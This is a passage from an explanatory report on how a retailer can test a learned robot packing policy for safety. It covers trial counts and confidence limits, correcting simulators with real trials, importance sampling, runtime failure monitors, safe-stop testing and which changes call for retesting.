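Suppose instead that the retailer fixes the height and the camera but has to keep the daylight and the new tray position. The robot packed 80% of orders with only the daylight changed and 65% with only the tray moved, compared with 90% in the control. If the effects were independent, it would pack 0.80 × 0.65 / 0.90 = 58% of orders with both changes, or about 12 of 20. If it packs only five of 20, the two changes probably make each other worse. For example, the new tray position might put the scissors in a patch of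 glare.

The last trials take place at the second bench with everything in its final position, because the retailer may have overlooked a difference. If the robot does much worse there than in the recreated set-up, the tester should compare the robot's camera images from the two benches. A shiny pipe behind the tray or a reflection from the roller track may be obvious in the images even if nobody noticed it at the bench. The robot should not work beside anyone there until the retailer has found the cause and repeated the trials.

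## How many trials are enough, and how far can simulation replace them?

In 20 trials with daylight on the bench, the packing robot broke no safety rules. But a robot that breaks a rule in one trial out of eight on average would still have a 7% chance of completing 20 clean trials. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, puts the highest failure rate compatible with 20 clean trials at 13.9%. More trials lower this limit slowly, to 5.8% after 50 clean trials.

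### What a clean run proves

Suppose a policy breaks a safety rule in a share p of its trials. The chance that n independent trials are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the limit is close to 3/n. The table applies this limit to a robot that makes 5,000 picks a day (an illustrative number). Each trial is one pick, from the tray to the carton.

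| Clean trials | Upper limit | 3/n | Failures per day at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 1,294 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% | 244 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% | 50 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% | 5 |

*Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies of robot arms often use only 10 to 60 trials. Even if every trial succeeds, hundreds of failures a day remain possible.

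The robot may fail much less often than the limit suggests, since the limit is not a forecast. The 95% means that if many retailers ran such a test, at most 5% of them would calculate a limit below their own robot's true failure rate.

If some trials fail, an exact binomial formula gives the upper limit on the failure rate. *CORE-RL* (2026) approves a policy only when this limit is no higher than the failure rate the user will accept. To show a rate below 1% with 95% confidence, the retailer needs 299 trials with no failures, 473 with one or 628 with two.

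The retailer has to choose one of these plans before it starts. If it planned 299 trials but was willing to extend the test to 473 after one failure, a robot with a true failure rate of 1% would have a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%, because it could pass at either point.

### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use and that they all test the same policy.

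*Physical AI* warns that shared set-ups, operators and continuous running can make trials resemble one another. Suppose the retailer runs 300 trials in ten sessions of 30, and results within a session have a correlation of 0.1. A standard correction divides 300 by 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9, giving the equivalent of 77 independent trials. The upper limit on the failure rate then rises from 1% to 3.8%. The retailer can't estimate the correlation from a run without failures, because all the results are the same. It should therefore spread the trials over different days, deliveries and packers, and set up the bench afresh each time.

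Testing only hard cases breaks the assumption that trials reflect real use. Suppose 15 of 300 trials with hard cases break a rule, and such cases make up 2% of picks. Hard cases then add 5% × 2% = 0.1 percentage points to the overall failure rate, but the trials don't measure failures in the other 98% of picks. Even if every hard case passed, the other picks could still fail, since a tray that looks easy to a person may be hard for the policy.

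Retesting after each fix breaks the assumption that the policy stays the same. Restarting the count after every fix isn't enough if the supplier reports only the version that passes. A policy that fails 5% of the time has a 4.6% chance of completing 60 clean trials. If the supplier tests ten versions with this same failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is 38%.

Bloomfield and colleagues' *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls for some road testing of every software version of a self-driving vehicle, even when earlier versions show a trend of improvement. The retailer should freeze the policy, fix the number of new trials in advance, run them, and record every earlier attempt in the safety case.

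The number of problems fixed is a poor substitute for this final test. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

### Dividing the trials among scenarios

The overall failure rate is the average of the failure rates in all scenarios, weighted by each scenario's share of the work. A random sample of orders estimates this rate directly, but it contains few of the scenarios that could cause serious injury.

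The retailer can instead decide how many violations per day it would tolerate in each scenario and calculate how many clean trials it needs. The number of trials is about three times the picks per day divided by the tolerable violations per day. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

| Scenario | Picks per day | Tolerable violations | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scissors pass a hand | 100 | 1 in 100 days | 30,000 |
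| Jars stand close together | 200 | 1 in 5 days | 3,000 |
| Everything else | 4,700 | 47 a day | 300 |

At 60 staged trials a day, the scissors trials alone would take 500 working days. This is a reason to change the installation rather than run the trials, for example by adding the safety function that stops both arms whenever a hand is in the hand-over area.

If the budget is fixed at 600 trials, the retailer can weight each scenario by the harm a violation could cause. The weights are judgements of how much worse one violation is than another, whereas the severity levels in the ranked list give only an order. If no trial produces a violation, the upper limit on weighted harm is roughly the sum over scenarios of weight × share of picks × 3/n, where n is the number of trials in that scenario. That sum is smallest when n is proportional to √(weight × share).

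| Scenario | Share of picks | Weight | Trials divided by share | Trials divided by √(weight × share) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scissors pass a hand | 2% | 1,000 | 12 | 442 |
| Jars stand close together | 4% | 10 | 24 | 62 |
| Everything else | 94% | 1 | 564 | 96 |

If all trials are clean, the square-root rule lowers the limit for scissors from 22% to 0.7% but raises the limit for everything else from 0.5% to 3.1%. Each limit has a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that all three hold could be as low as 85%. To be 95% confident in all three at once, the retailer can replace 3/n with 4.1/n.

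The best way to divide trials among scenarios depends on where the faults are, if the aim is to find faults rather than measure a failure rate. Zhao and colleagues compare equal numbers of trials per scenario with random sampling from real use, and show that neither is always better. Suppose there are 20 scenarios and 400 trials, and the robot fails in only one scenario, 10% of the time. If that scenario makes up 1% of the robot's work, equal division has an 88% chance of revealing the fault and random sampling has a 33% chance. If the scenario makes up 30% of the work, random sampling is almost certain to reveal the fault, while the chance with equal division stays at 88%. The retailer doesn't know which case applies, which is another reason to run both kinds of trial.

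Testers can also use the results so far to choose the next trial. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compares six methods of doing this, varying camera viewpoint, table height and object position within a limit of 100 real trials. Such methods are suited to finding weak points rather than estimating the failure rate in service.

### Correcting a simulator with real trials

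A simulator can run thousands of trials overnight, but its results may be wrong. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a small number of real trials to correct them. Their method, SureSim, applies a statistical technique called prediction-powered inference. The estimate is:

simulated average + average of (real result − simulated result) over paired trials

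A pair is a real trial and a simulated trial with the same object in the same position. Suppose the retailer simulates 1,000 set-ups and the robot packs 90% of the orders. The retailer then picks 60 of those set-ups at random and repeats them at the bench (numbers are illustrative).

| | Simulated robot succeeds | Simulated robot fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Real robot succeeds** | 47 | 1 |
| **Real robot fails** | 4 | 8 |

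In these 60 pairs, the real robot succeeded 48 times (80%) and the simulated one 51 times (85%), an average difference of −5 percentage points. The simulated robot succeeded in 90% of all 1,000 set-ups, so the estimate is 90 − 5 = 85%. This is higher than the 80% from the real trials alone because the 60 set-ups happened to be harder than the rest, with a lower success rate in simulation.

The precision depends on how much the differences vary from pair to pair. Here their variance is 5/60 − 0.05² = 0.08, compared with 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for the real results. Halving the variance improves precision about as much as doubling the number of real trials, apart from a small error because the retailer simulated only 1,000 set-ups.

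A simulator that is wrong by the same amount every time would therefore be ideal. The Veo video simulator consistently predicted success rates that were too low, and paired trials could correct such an error. How many real trials they would save depends on how well its individual predictions match real runs, which can't be judged from a correlation between average success rates. If the policy always fails in the simulator, as the VLAs did in Kim's industrial scenarios, pairing would save no real trials, because the difference between each pair of results would equal the real result.

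### Why SureSim saves only a fifth to a quarter of the trials

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a real arm that picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They made a 3D model of each object from a single photograph. They tested two policies, one that had learned only to pick up a tomato and place it on a plate, and a version of π0 trained further on seven objects. With 60 paired trials and hundreds of extra simulations, SureSim reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25% for the first policy and over 20% for π0. This means 60 real trials and a simulator gave about as much precision as 75 to 80 real trials alone.

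The variances show what limited the saving. Scores ran from 0 for no grasp to 1 for a completed task.

| Policy and starting positions | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task policy, five positions | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 |
| π0, four positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 |
| π0, the three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 |

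For the single-task policy, the differences varied about half as much as the real scores. With a very large number of trials, this would save nearly half of them. SureSim saves less because its guarantee has to hold with only 60 pairs and without assuming anything about how the scores are distributed. It has to allow for extreme differences that may not appear in those pairs, and a difference can range from −1 to 1, while a score ranges only from 0 to 1.

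Extra simulations can't remove the uncertainty in the correction, which comes from the real trials. For π0, the interval had almost stopped shrinking after 500 extra simulations.

The last row of the table matters most for safety. In the three easier positions, π0 nearly always succeeded, with an average score of 0.98. The real scores varied so little that the simulator mostly added noise, and SureSim saved no real trials. The same problem arises when a policy rarely breaks a safety rule. If its true violation rate is 1%, there is a 55% chance that 60 real trials will contain no violations, leaving none to base the correction on. Peng and colleagues also found almost no correlation between simulated and real violation rates. The retailer should therefore not assume that a saving measured on task success will apply to the scissors claim.

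Zhao and colleagues propose checking a simulator against real data before relying on it. In their invented example, 17 of 500 real scenarios end in a near miss (3.4%), as do 45 of 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The check requires 95% confidence that the two rates differ by less than 2 percentage points. The confidence is only 83%, so the simulator needs more runs or a better model. They warn that if failures are very rare, a small real sample will usually contain none. A simulator that also misses those failures would then pass the check.

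### Comparing two policies with fewer trials

The retailer may need many trials even to find out whether the supplier's update is better than the old version. *Physical AI* calculates that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy, for a test with a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

A sequential test can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Snyder and colleagues' method, N-SCORE, keeps a running score that starts at 1. Suppose the tester runs the old and new versions once each per round. If only the new version passes, the score is multiplied by 1.5, and if only the old one passes, by 0.5. If both pass or both fail, it stays the same. When the score reaches 20, the tester concludes that the new version is better. Eight rounds that only the new version passes would be enough if the old one were never the only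 one to pass, because 1.5⁸ is 25.6.

If the new version is no better, the score does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, or 5%. The tester can therefore check the score after every round without increasing the risk of a false conclusion. N-SCORE also adjusts the multipliers before each round, using only the results of earlier rounds.

Snyder and colleagues applied the method to existing results from five tasks on real robots, with up to 50 trials per policy and task. With scores for partial progress, it needed 286 trials instead of the full 500. With only success-or-failure scores, the best sequential method needed 376. In simulation, N-SCORE with partial scores needed 598 trials instead of 2,000. On one real task, bicycle rotor installation, no method reached a decision within 50 trials per policy.

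The retailer could do the same with its four grades for near misses, provided it turns them into scores before the trials start. Partial progress on the task would be the wrong measure of safety. The method also assumes that the trials are independent and that conditions don't change, and the better of two versions may still be too dangerous to use.

*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to several policies. The method gives more trials to policies that are hard to tell apart and needs up to 50% fewer real trials than other statistically sound methods. It can use simulation to decide where to start. An inaccurate simulator reduces the number of trials saved, but doesn't raise the chance of a wrong ranking above the limit the tester set.

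### Betting against possible failure rates

*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) uses a similar running score to find a range for one robot's performance. The method bets against every possible failure rate, and rules out a rate if the bet against it turns a starting stake of 1 into 20. It uses simulators to help set how much to bet, but only real trials determine whether a bet wins. The range is therefore valid however poor the simulators are, though poor ones can make it wider. Unlike SureSim, the method doesn't need matched pairs.

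Across the comparisons Chen and Weng combined, the ranges were on average 51.6% narrower than those of other methods, and 32% narrower with 30 or fewer real trials. These comparisons did not include SureSim. The data included artificial numbers, a humanoid following joystick commands, and recorded tests of a wheeled robot arm and a four-legged robot, but no learned policy packing goods.

These gains don't lower the zero-failure limit. To rule out a failure rate of 10% with 95% confidence, the method's bet against that rate must grow to 20 times the starting stake. Each clean trial can multiply the stake by at most 1/0.9, because a larger bet would risk a negative balance after a failure. The stake is therefore at most 19.1 times its starting value after 28 clean trials and 21.2 times after 29, so the method can't rule out 10% before the 29th trial. The formula 1 − 0.05^(1/n) gives the same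 answer. Simulators can narrow the range when results vary, but they can't make 29 clean trials stronger evidence about rare failures.

### Testing rare cases more often

Importance sampling tests dangerous cases more often than they occur in real use, then corrects for this by weighting each result. The weight is the case's share of real use divided by its share of the tests.

As an illustration, suppose the cardboard sleeve is loose in 1% of scissors picks. The retailer runs 200 trials, half with a loose sleeve and half with a firm one. The robot breaks a safety rule in ten of the loose-sleeve trials and none of the firm-sleeve trials.

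| Sleeve | Share in real use | Share in tests | Weight | Trials | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 100 | 10 |
| Firm | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 100 | 0 |

The estimated violation rate is (10 × 0.02 + 0 × 1.98) / 200 = 0.1%. With 200 ordinary picks, the retailer would have seen about two loose sleeves and probably no violations.

The estimate of 0.1% is fragile, however. A single violation in the 100 trials with firm sleeves would have raised it to 1.1%. Even with no violations, those trials are compatible with a violation rate of almost 3% for firm sleeves, so 0.1% is not an upper limit. The estimate also assumes that 1% of sleeves are loose, and it would triple if 3% were.

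The method is seriously misleading if the tests leave out a kind of failure. Suppose the worker wears gloves in 2% of picks, and the robot breaks a rule in 10% of those. These failures add 0.2 percentage points, so the true rate is about 0.3%. If every trial uses a bare dummy hand, the estimate will stay near 0.1% and look reassuringly steady, no matter how many trials the retailer runs. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which studies language models, calls this problem "under-coverage". It also occurs when the tests include a kind of failure but far too seldom, because a few results then carry very large weights.

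DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* recommends drawing some of the trials from ordinary use, which is a partial remedy. If half the trials are ordinary picks, no weight can exceed 2, and every situation that occurs in service has some chance of appearing, though that chance may still be small. Among 100 ordinary picks, the retailer would have only an 18% chance of seeing a violation with gloves.

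In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to test a simulated walking robot. The robot failed about 3.6 times in 10,000 runs, so ordinary testing would need about 2,800 runs to see one failure. They also used the method on a real robot arm whose task was to put a banana on a plate. From 50 trials, they estimated that the original policy failed 11.2% of the time, with a 95% interval from 6.2% to 16.7%.

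The weights on those 50 trials were so uneven that the trials gave only about as much information as 12 equally weighted ones. He and his colleagues calculated the interval by repeatedly resampling the 50 recorded trials, so it can't account for kinds of failure that didn't occur in them. The true uncertainty may well be larger than the interval suggests.

### Can tests alone show that serious harm is very rare?

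The retailer wants the robot to cause fewer injuries than manual packing, which caused two cuts in five years. If people packed 5,000 items a day for 250 days a year, the rate was one cut in about 3.1 million picks. To show with 95% confidence that the robot does better, the retailer would need about 9.4 million picks without an injury. This would take seven and a half years of normal work, with the worker exposed to the risk throughout. At 60 staged trials a day, it would take 625 years.

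Some industries have far stricter requirements, such as less than one failure in a billion hours (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*). *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that a tester would need about three billion runs without failure to show a failure rate of one in a billion runs. Computers can run some programs that often, but nobody can run a robot with real scissors that many times. A simulator could complete the runs, but testers would then have to show that it reproduces events that happen once in millions of picks, and they wouldn't have the real data to do so.

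Tests can still support part of such a claim if other evidence covers the rest. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* suggests proving most of a program's possible inputs safe and testing only the remainder. Nobody can prove this for a large VLA, but the retailer can divide an injury into events that all have to happen together:

- A hand is in the hand-over area in 2% of picks, according to a week of observation.
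- With a hand there, the robot makes a dangerous movement with a blade in at most 0.1% of picks, according to 3,000 clean trials with a dummy hand.
- The safety function fails to stop the arm at most once in 1,000 times, according to its certificate and the integrator's tests.

With these illustrative numbers, the first two events would occur together once in 50,000 picks, or once every ten days. The safety function reduces this to once in 50 million picks, well below the rate for manual packing.

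The multiplication is valid only if the safety function doesn't fail for the same reason as the policy. If both depend on one camera, a smeared lens could both cause the dangerous movement and prevent the stop. The rate also has to come from trials with a hand in view, not an empty bench, because the hand itself may change what the policy does.

Bayesian statistics can also combine tests with other evidence, by starting with a degree of belief based on the design and updating it with the test results. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a stop function has no design fault, and believes that a faulty one would fail in 1% of tests. After 300 tests without a failure, the assessor's confidence rises to 99.5%. If a faulty one would fail only once in 100,000 tests, the same 300 tests leave the confidence at 90%.

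For very rare failures, nearly all the confidence must therefore come from evidence other than testing. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) makes this point about self-driving cars. It also proposes a cautious version of the method that needs only partial prior beliefs and assumes the least favourable case that fits them.

An engineer can justify strong confidence in a stop function by inspecting its circuits, calculating how often its parts fail and checking that a single fault still leads to a stop, but nobody can do this for the parameters of a learned policy. The retailer should therefore look for evidence about what limits harm whatever the policy does, such as the stop function, the force limits and the shape of the goods. If the scissors came in a rigid box instead of a cardboard sleeve, the retailer could test the box by dropping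 and crushing it, and would no longer need thousands of trials to show how the robot lays the scissors down.

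## How should the robot be watched in service, and which changes call for new tests?

After 3,000 clean trials, the packing robot could still break a safety rule five times a day, so some dangerous behaviour may first appear in service. A *runtime monitor* is software that watches the robot at work and warns or intervenes when failure looks likely. It may catch failures that the tests missed, but unlike a safety function it has no rated reliability, so the retailer still needs the scanner, the force limits and the protective stop.

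### Unfamiliar images and uncertain movements

A monitor called FIPER raises an alarm when the camera images are unfamiliar and the policy's planned movements are also uncertain. Römer, Kobras and colleagues designed it to work without examples of failure, because staging failures can endanger the robot and its surroundings (*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, 2025).

FIPER measures unfamiliarity with two small networks. The first has random parameters that never change. Engineers train the second to reproduce the first's output on images from successful runs. The outputs nearly match on similar images and diverge on unfamiliar ones, so the gap between them is the score. Both networks take the policy's internal representation of the image as input, so a retailer would need the supplier's help to install the monitor.

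To measure uncertainty, the software draws many chunks from the policy for the same images and sorts the planned positions into bins. It calculates the entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of samples in each bin. If half the samples pass just to the left of a jar and half just to the right, they fill two bins and the entropy is ln 2, or 0.69. If they scatter evenly over ten bins, it is ln 10, or 2.30. The samples may be equally far apart on average in both cases, but only scattered samples show that the policy has no clear plan. FIPER adds up each score over the last few chunks, so a single odd image has less effect.

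The alarm thresholds come from successful runs, 50 for each simulated task and ten for each real one. Römer and colleagues tested several settings on three simulated and two real tasks:

| Alarm requires | Threshold | Failures caught | False alarms in successful runs | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signs | Set separately for each moment | 91% | 35% | 30% of the time limit |
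| Both signs | Varies over time, set for the run as a whole | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both signs | Constant | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Either sign | Constant | 93% | 57% | 20% |

The first row shows the version they prefer. Its threshold limits false alarms at each moment, but they add up over a run. The thresholds in the second and third rows should have limited false alarms to between 1% and 10% of successful runs. The measured rates were higher, probably because the guarantee covers only runs under the same conditions as the calibration runs, and the tests included altered objects and positions.

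Römer and colleagues also picked the type of threshold that worked best on these same tasks, so results on a new task may be worse. None of the policies was a VLA. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs not flagged, ranged from 66% for sorting blocks to 96% for pushing a chair.

### Erratic movement and lack of progress

A policy can also fail without any sign of uncertainty, for example by smoothly packing the wrong jar. Sentinel, a monitor described in Agia's thesis, therefore checks the robot's progress as well as its movements. It raises an alarm if the robot fails either check.

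The first check compares successive chunks. Suppose the policy plans 16 movements but the arm carries out only eight before the policy plans again. The last eight movements of the old plan then cover the same moments as the first eight of the new one. The software samples many versions of both plans, measures how much the two plans differ over those shared moments and adds up the differences over the run. It raises an alarm when the total passes the level that 95% of successful runs stayed below. A policy that keeps switching between passing a jar on the left and on the right would soon pass that level.

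The second check uses a vision-language model to judge whether the robot is failing, given the video so far, a task description, the elapsed time and the time limit. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer. That is fast enough to notice a stalled robot but too slow to react to a hand, which at 1 metre per second crosses the packing bench's hand-over area in 0.6 seconds.

Agia tested Sentinel on a real robot that pushed a chair, in ten failed and ten successful runs. The movement check caught eight of the failures and the vision-language model caught nine. Together they caught all ten, with one false alarm. In simulated tasks where the robots mostly failed by not making progress, the movement check caught 44% of failures, compared with 93% for both checks together. The two checks complement each other, but the chair test was small. A monitor that misses 26% of failures, or one that raises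 false alarms in 39% of successful runs, could have produced the same results.

A check's accuracy also depends heavily on its settings. Agia reports a balanced accuracy of over 90% for the movement check on a simulated task with a T-shaped block. Römer and colleagues measured 71% on data from the same experiments, after they changed how the check added up its scores and set its threshold. A supplier should therefore report results for the exact settings it will install.

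### What the 2026 monitors add

A user whose supplier won't give access to the network could still use a monitor that needs only the robot's movement commands. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one that calculates two numbers for each chunk of commands: how much it differs from the previous chunk where the two overlap, and how large the commanded movements are. A small network turns these numbers into a probability of failure. Unlike FIPER and Sentinel, this monitor has to be trained on failed runs as well as successful ones.

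In simulation, using only the first quarter of each run, ActProbe scored a failed run higher than a successful one about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did much worse when Huang and colleagues replayed recordings of a real robot, a Unitree G1-D humanoid, using a threshold meant to allow false alarms in at most 15% of successful runs. ActProbe correctly judged six of 12 runs in which the robot had to pick up a pear, and five of 12 with a milk carton.

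ActProbe was the best of the three monitors, as the other two got at most three runs right per task. But it did no better than giving the same answer every time, if that answer is well chosen, because either "always a failure" or "always a success" must be right for at least six of any 12 runs. ActProbe's threshold came entirely from simulated runs with a different robot, which may explain much of its poor performance.

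Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) address this mismatch between calibration and service in *SAFECAST*. Their monitor reads a VLA's internal state, and they train it and set its thresholds on deliberately varied runs, with extra objects on the table or reworded instructions. On a real arm controlled by π0, the varied runs raised the monitor's F1 score from 0.41 to 0.54. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught.

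A monitor that raised an alarm in every run would have scored 0.73, however, because about 58% of the runs failed. With another policy, π0-FAST, SAFECAST scored 0.81 and constant alarms would have scored 0.77. These results support recalibrating a monitor for the conditions it will meet, but they don't support relying on it afterwards. The monitor also generally did worse when Rajaprakash and colleagues pooled all the visual and language changes they had devised than when they used only extra objects and rewording. A buyer should ask for the detection rate and the false alarm rate separately, because F1 doesn't count the successful runs in which the monitor correctly raises no alarm.

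### Can a vision-language model warn in time?

*Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether three small open models could give early warning of danger in recordings of mobile robots driving among people and obstacles. The models received 34,912 images, with up to 31 earlier images for context, and had to label each situation as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. The correct labels came mainly from measured distances.

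None of the 96 combinations of model, input and history length recognised more than 1.06% of the unsafe images. The highest overall accuracy was 73.4%, but labelling every image safe would have given 71.6%.

The models did better at warning before an unsafe event. Farooq and colleagues counted a warning as useful if it left enough time to react and brake, and came no more than five seconds earlier than necessary. The best configuration gave useful warnings for 19 of 86 events. It warned too early for 49, too late for 11, and not at all for 7. Other configurations gave some warning before 84 events, but a model that warned constantly would have done so before all 86.

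These were general-purpose models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and no training for the task, so larger or specialised ones may do much better. The retailer can use such a model to find stalled runs and sort video, but not to protect people's hands until someone demonstrates that improvement at the packing bench.

### The cost of false alarms

Even a false alarm rate of 5% per trial would cause 250 needless stops daily at 5,000 picks a day, counting each pick as a trial. If the worker needs 30 seconds to check the robot and restart it, those stops take more than two hours in total. FIPER's preferred setting, with false alarms in 35% of successful runs, would cause about 1,750 stops a day.

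Most alarms would also be false because dangerous picks are rare. Suppose the robot breaks a safety rule once in 1,000 picks and the monitor catches 90% of these (illustrative numbers). The monitor would then raise four or five genuine alarms a day and about 250 false ones, so only one alarm in 56 would be genuine. So many false alarms would make the work more dangerous as well as slower. A worker who has restarted the robot dozens of times for no reason will probably stop looking before pressing the button, and each restart can recreate the scenario from the ranked list in which a stalled robot resumes with scissors in its gripper.

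The retailer can reduce the number of stops by letting an alarm stop the robot only on picks where scissors pass a hand. There are about 100 of these picks a day, so a 5% false-alarm rate would cause about five needless stops. On other picks, an alarm could save the video or slow the arms.

More calibration runs also help. With *n* successful runs, the standard method for setting thresholds can't guarantee a false alarm rate below 1/(n + 1). That is 9% with ten runs, 2% with 50 and 0.1% with 999. The robot makes thousands of picks a day, so the retailer can collect 999 successful ones during supervised work, spread over different days and packers. A rate of 0.1% would mean five needless stops a day. But the higher threshold needed for that rate will miss more failures, as FIPER's results show.

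A more basic limitation is that all four robot-arm monitors predict whether the robot will complete its task, so an unsafe run can count as a success. The retailer should therefore exclude runs with a safety violation when it sets thresholds. It should then stage violations with a dummy hand and count how many the monitor catches. If the monitor misses most of them, no safety claim should depend on it.

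### Testing the stop itself

An alarm helps only if stopping makes the situation safer. A humanoid that loses power falls over, so it needs a *fallback*, a prepared manoeuvre that brings it to a safe resting state. Whether the fallback works depends on what the robot is doing. It may be able to stop safely while standing still, but not while leaning forward on one foot.

*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents PRISM, a method that predicts when a stop will succeed. In the paper, a state is *stoppable* if the fallback, started from that state, has at least a chosen probability α of bringing the robot to its resting posture within a time limit. On the way, the robot must not fall, hit anything it shouldn't or exceed its joint limits. The resting posture is a stable stand with both feet on the ground and both arms raised alongside the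 body.

The choice of α depends on how often the robot stops. At 250 stops a day, a 99% success rate would still mean two or three failures a day, so a monitor with many false alarms could cause the falls it is meant to prevent.

Testing thousands of stops on a real humanoid would damage it, so Sun and colleagues copy states from the robot's ordinary work into a simulator, start the fallback from each one and record whether it succeeds. A network trained on many of these success-or-failure results learns to estimate the probability that the fallback will succeed from a given state.

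Most ordinary states are easy to stop from, so random sampling would produce few informative examples. After each round of training, PRISM therefore finds the kinds of state where the network's predictions are worst, which tend to lie near the boundary between states the robot can stop from and states it can't. It draws part of the next round's training sample from that region and the rest from ordinary work.

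For the same number of simulated stops, this sampling reduced the most dangerous error, classifying an unstoppable state as stoppable. Sun and colleagues also ran the trained monitor on a real humanoid, the Unitree G1, and report that it carried over from simulation. In service, such a monitor can start the fallback while the robot can still stop safely.

The predictions apply to one task, one known environment and one fallback, so a change to any of them requires new simulated stops. The resting posture also has to suit the load, because a humanoid that raised its arms while holding scissors could lift the blades to the height of a worker's face.

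The packing robot's arms can't fall over, but a stop could leave blades hanging in the hand-over area or let a jar slip. The retailer could test three kinds of stop (a monitor alarm, a protective stop and a power cut) at five moments of a pick with four kinds of load. These 60 trials would take one day of staged testing. One trial per combination will reveal only the obvious faults, so the retailer should repeat the combinations that involve scissors or glass. Each trial should include the restart, because the policy then has to continue from a position that may not appear in any demonstration.

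### Which changes reopen the safety case

ANSI/A3 R15.08-3-2026, the US standard for users of industrial mobile robots, calls for them to manage changes to the application and to its operating environment. Changes to the environment are easier to forget. For example, if a warehouse stacks pallets at a corner, a mobile robot may no longer detect people coming round the corner, even though nobody has touched the robot. The packing robot stays on its bench, but the same principle applies to changes in its lamps, goods and staff.

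The table maps six changes to the claims in the packing-bench safety case.

| Change | Claims it reopens | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | Scissors; jars; broken glass and unsleeved scissors; grip after a stop | All trials for these claims, with the count starting again at zero |
| New gripper | All six, because its shape affects contact forces and its weight affects stopping distances | Force and stopping measurements; power cuts with every kind of load; all trials of the policy |
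| New product, such as a glass vase | Jars, widened to include the vase; grip after a stop | Trials with the vase alone and beside similar-looking jars; power cuts while the robot holds it |
| New lighting | Scissors; jars; broken glass and unsleeved scissors | Trials for these claims in the brightest and dimmest light and in any glare; a check that the scanner's certificate covers the new lamps |
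| New staff | Scissors; the visitor claim, if they don't yet know the marked line | A week's observation of how often and how fast they reach in; scissors trials with their gloves and sleeves |
| Moved bench | All six, because a nearby wall could turn a harmless push into a crush | Force and stopping measurements; trials of each difference separately, then of the finished bench |

A model update reopens the claims about the force limits and the scanner only if it changes their software or settings. If the supplier retrains the policy to handle the vase, the first and third rows both apply. For each reopened claim, the retailer puts the diamond back in the safety-case diagram and restricts the work until it has the new evidence. It might keep scissors away from the robot while new packers settle in.

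Several of these changes also affect the monitor. Huang and colleagues trained an ActProbe network on one VLA and applied it to another without retraining. The network ranked a failed run above a successful one only 58% to 70% of the time, depending on the type of task. The retailer should therefore collect new calibration runs and stage the violations again after a model update.

Some changes go unreported. A supplier might install an update remotely, or a new delivery of scissors might have looser sleeves. To catch remote updates, the integrator's software can simply compare the policy's version with the one in the safety case at every start, and keep the robot switched off if they differ.

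For the second, the retailer can watch the monitor's daily alarm count, which can reveal gradual change even if most individual alarms are false. At a 5% alarm rate, 5,000 picks produce about 250 alarms, and chance alone would usually keep the count between about 220 and 280. A jump to 300 would suggest that something at the bench has changed. Picks on the same day resemble one another, so the count will vary somewhat more than this, and the retailer should compare it with previous weeks.

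### Turning alarms into new tests

Each genuine alarm and each entry in the packer's near-miss log should lead to a decision about testing. The reviewer checks whether the situation is already on the ranked list. If not, a tester recreates it with a dummy hand, finds out which circumstances matter and adds it to the list with scores. The retailer also records it in the safety case as a doubt about the claim it affects. If the situation could cause a permanent injury, the retailer suspends that part of the work until the doubt is resolved.

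If staff reviewed only the alarms, the retailer would learn only about failures that the monitor can already detect. Staff should therefore also watch a random sample of runs without an alarm, perhaps 50 a week. The packer's log is another check on the monitor. If the packer recorded 20 near misses in a month and the monitor raised an alarm in 12 of them, it caught 60%. The other eight are especially useful because only the packer noticed them.

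The supplier can use the same records to improve the policy. Agia describes CUPID, a method that uses recorded runs to estimate how much each training demonstration helped or harmed the robot's performance. A supplier could use it to find and remove the demonstrations behind a recurring bad grasp. The retailer should still keep some versions of each new scenario secret for later tests.

### Can a user afford to retest every update?

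Suppliers improve their policies continually, and a common objection is that no user can repeat its tests after every update. The retailer, for example, would need 50 working days to run the 3,000 clean trials with scissors and a dummy hand at 60 trials a day. If the supplier released an update every month, the next version would arrive before the retailer had finished testing the last one.

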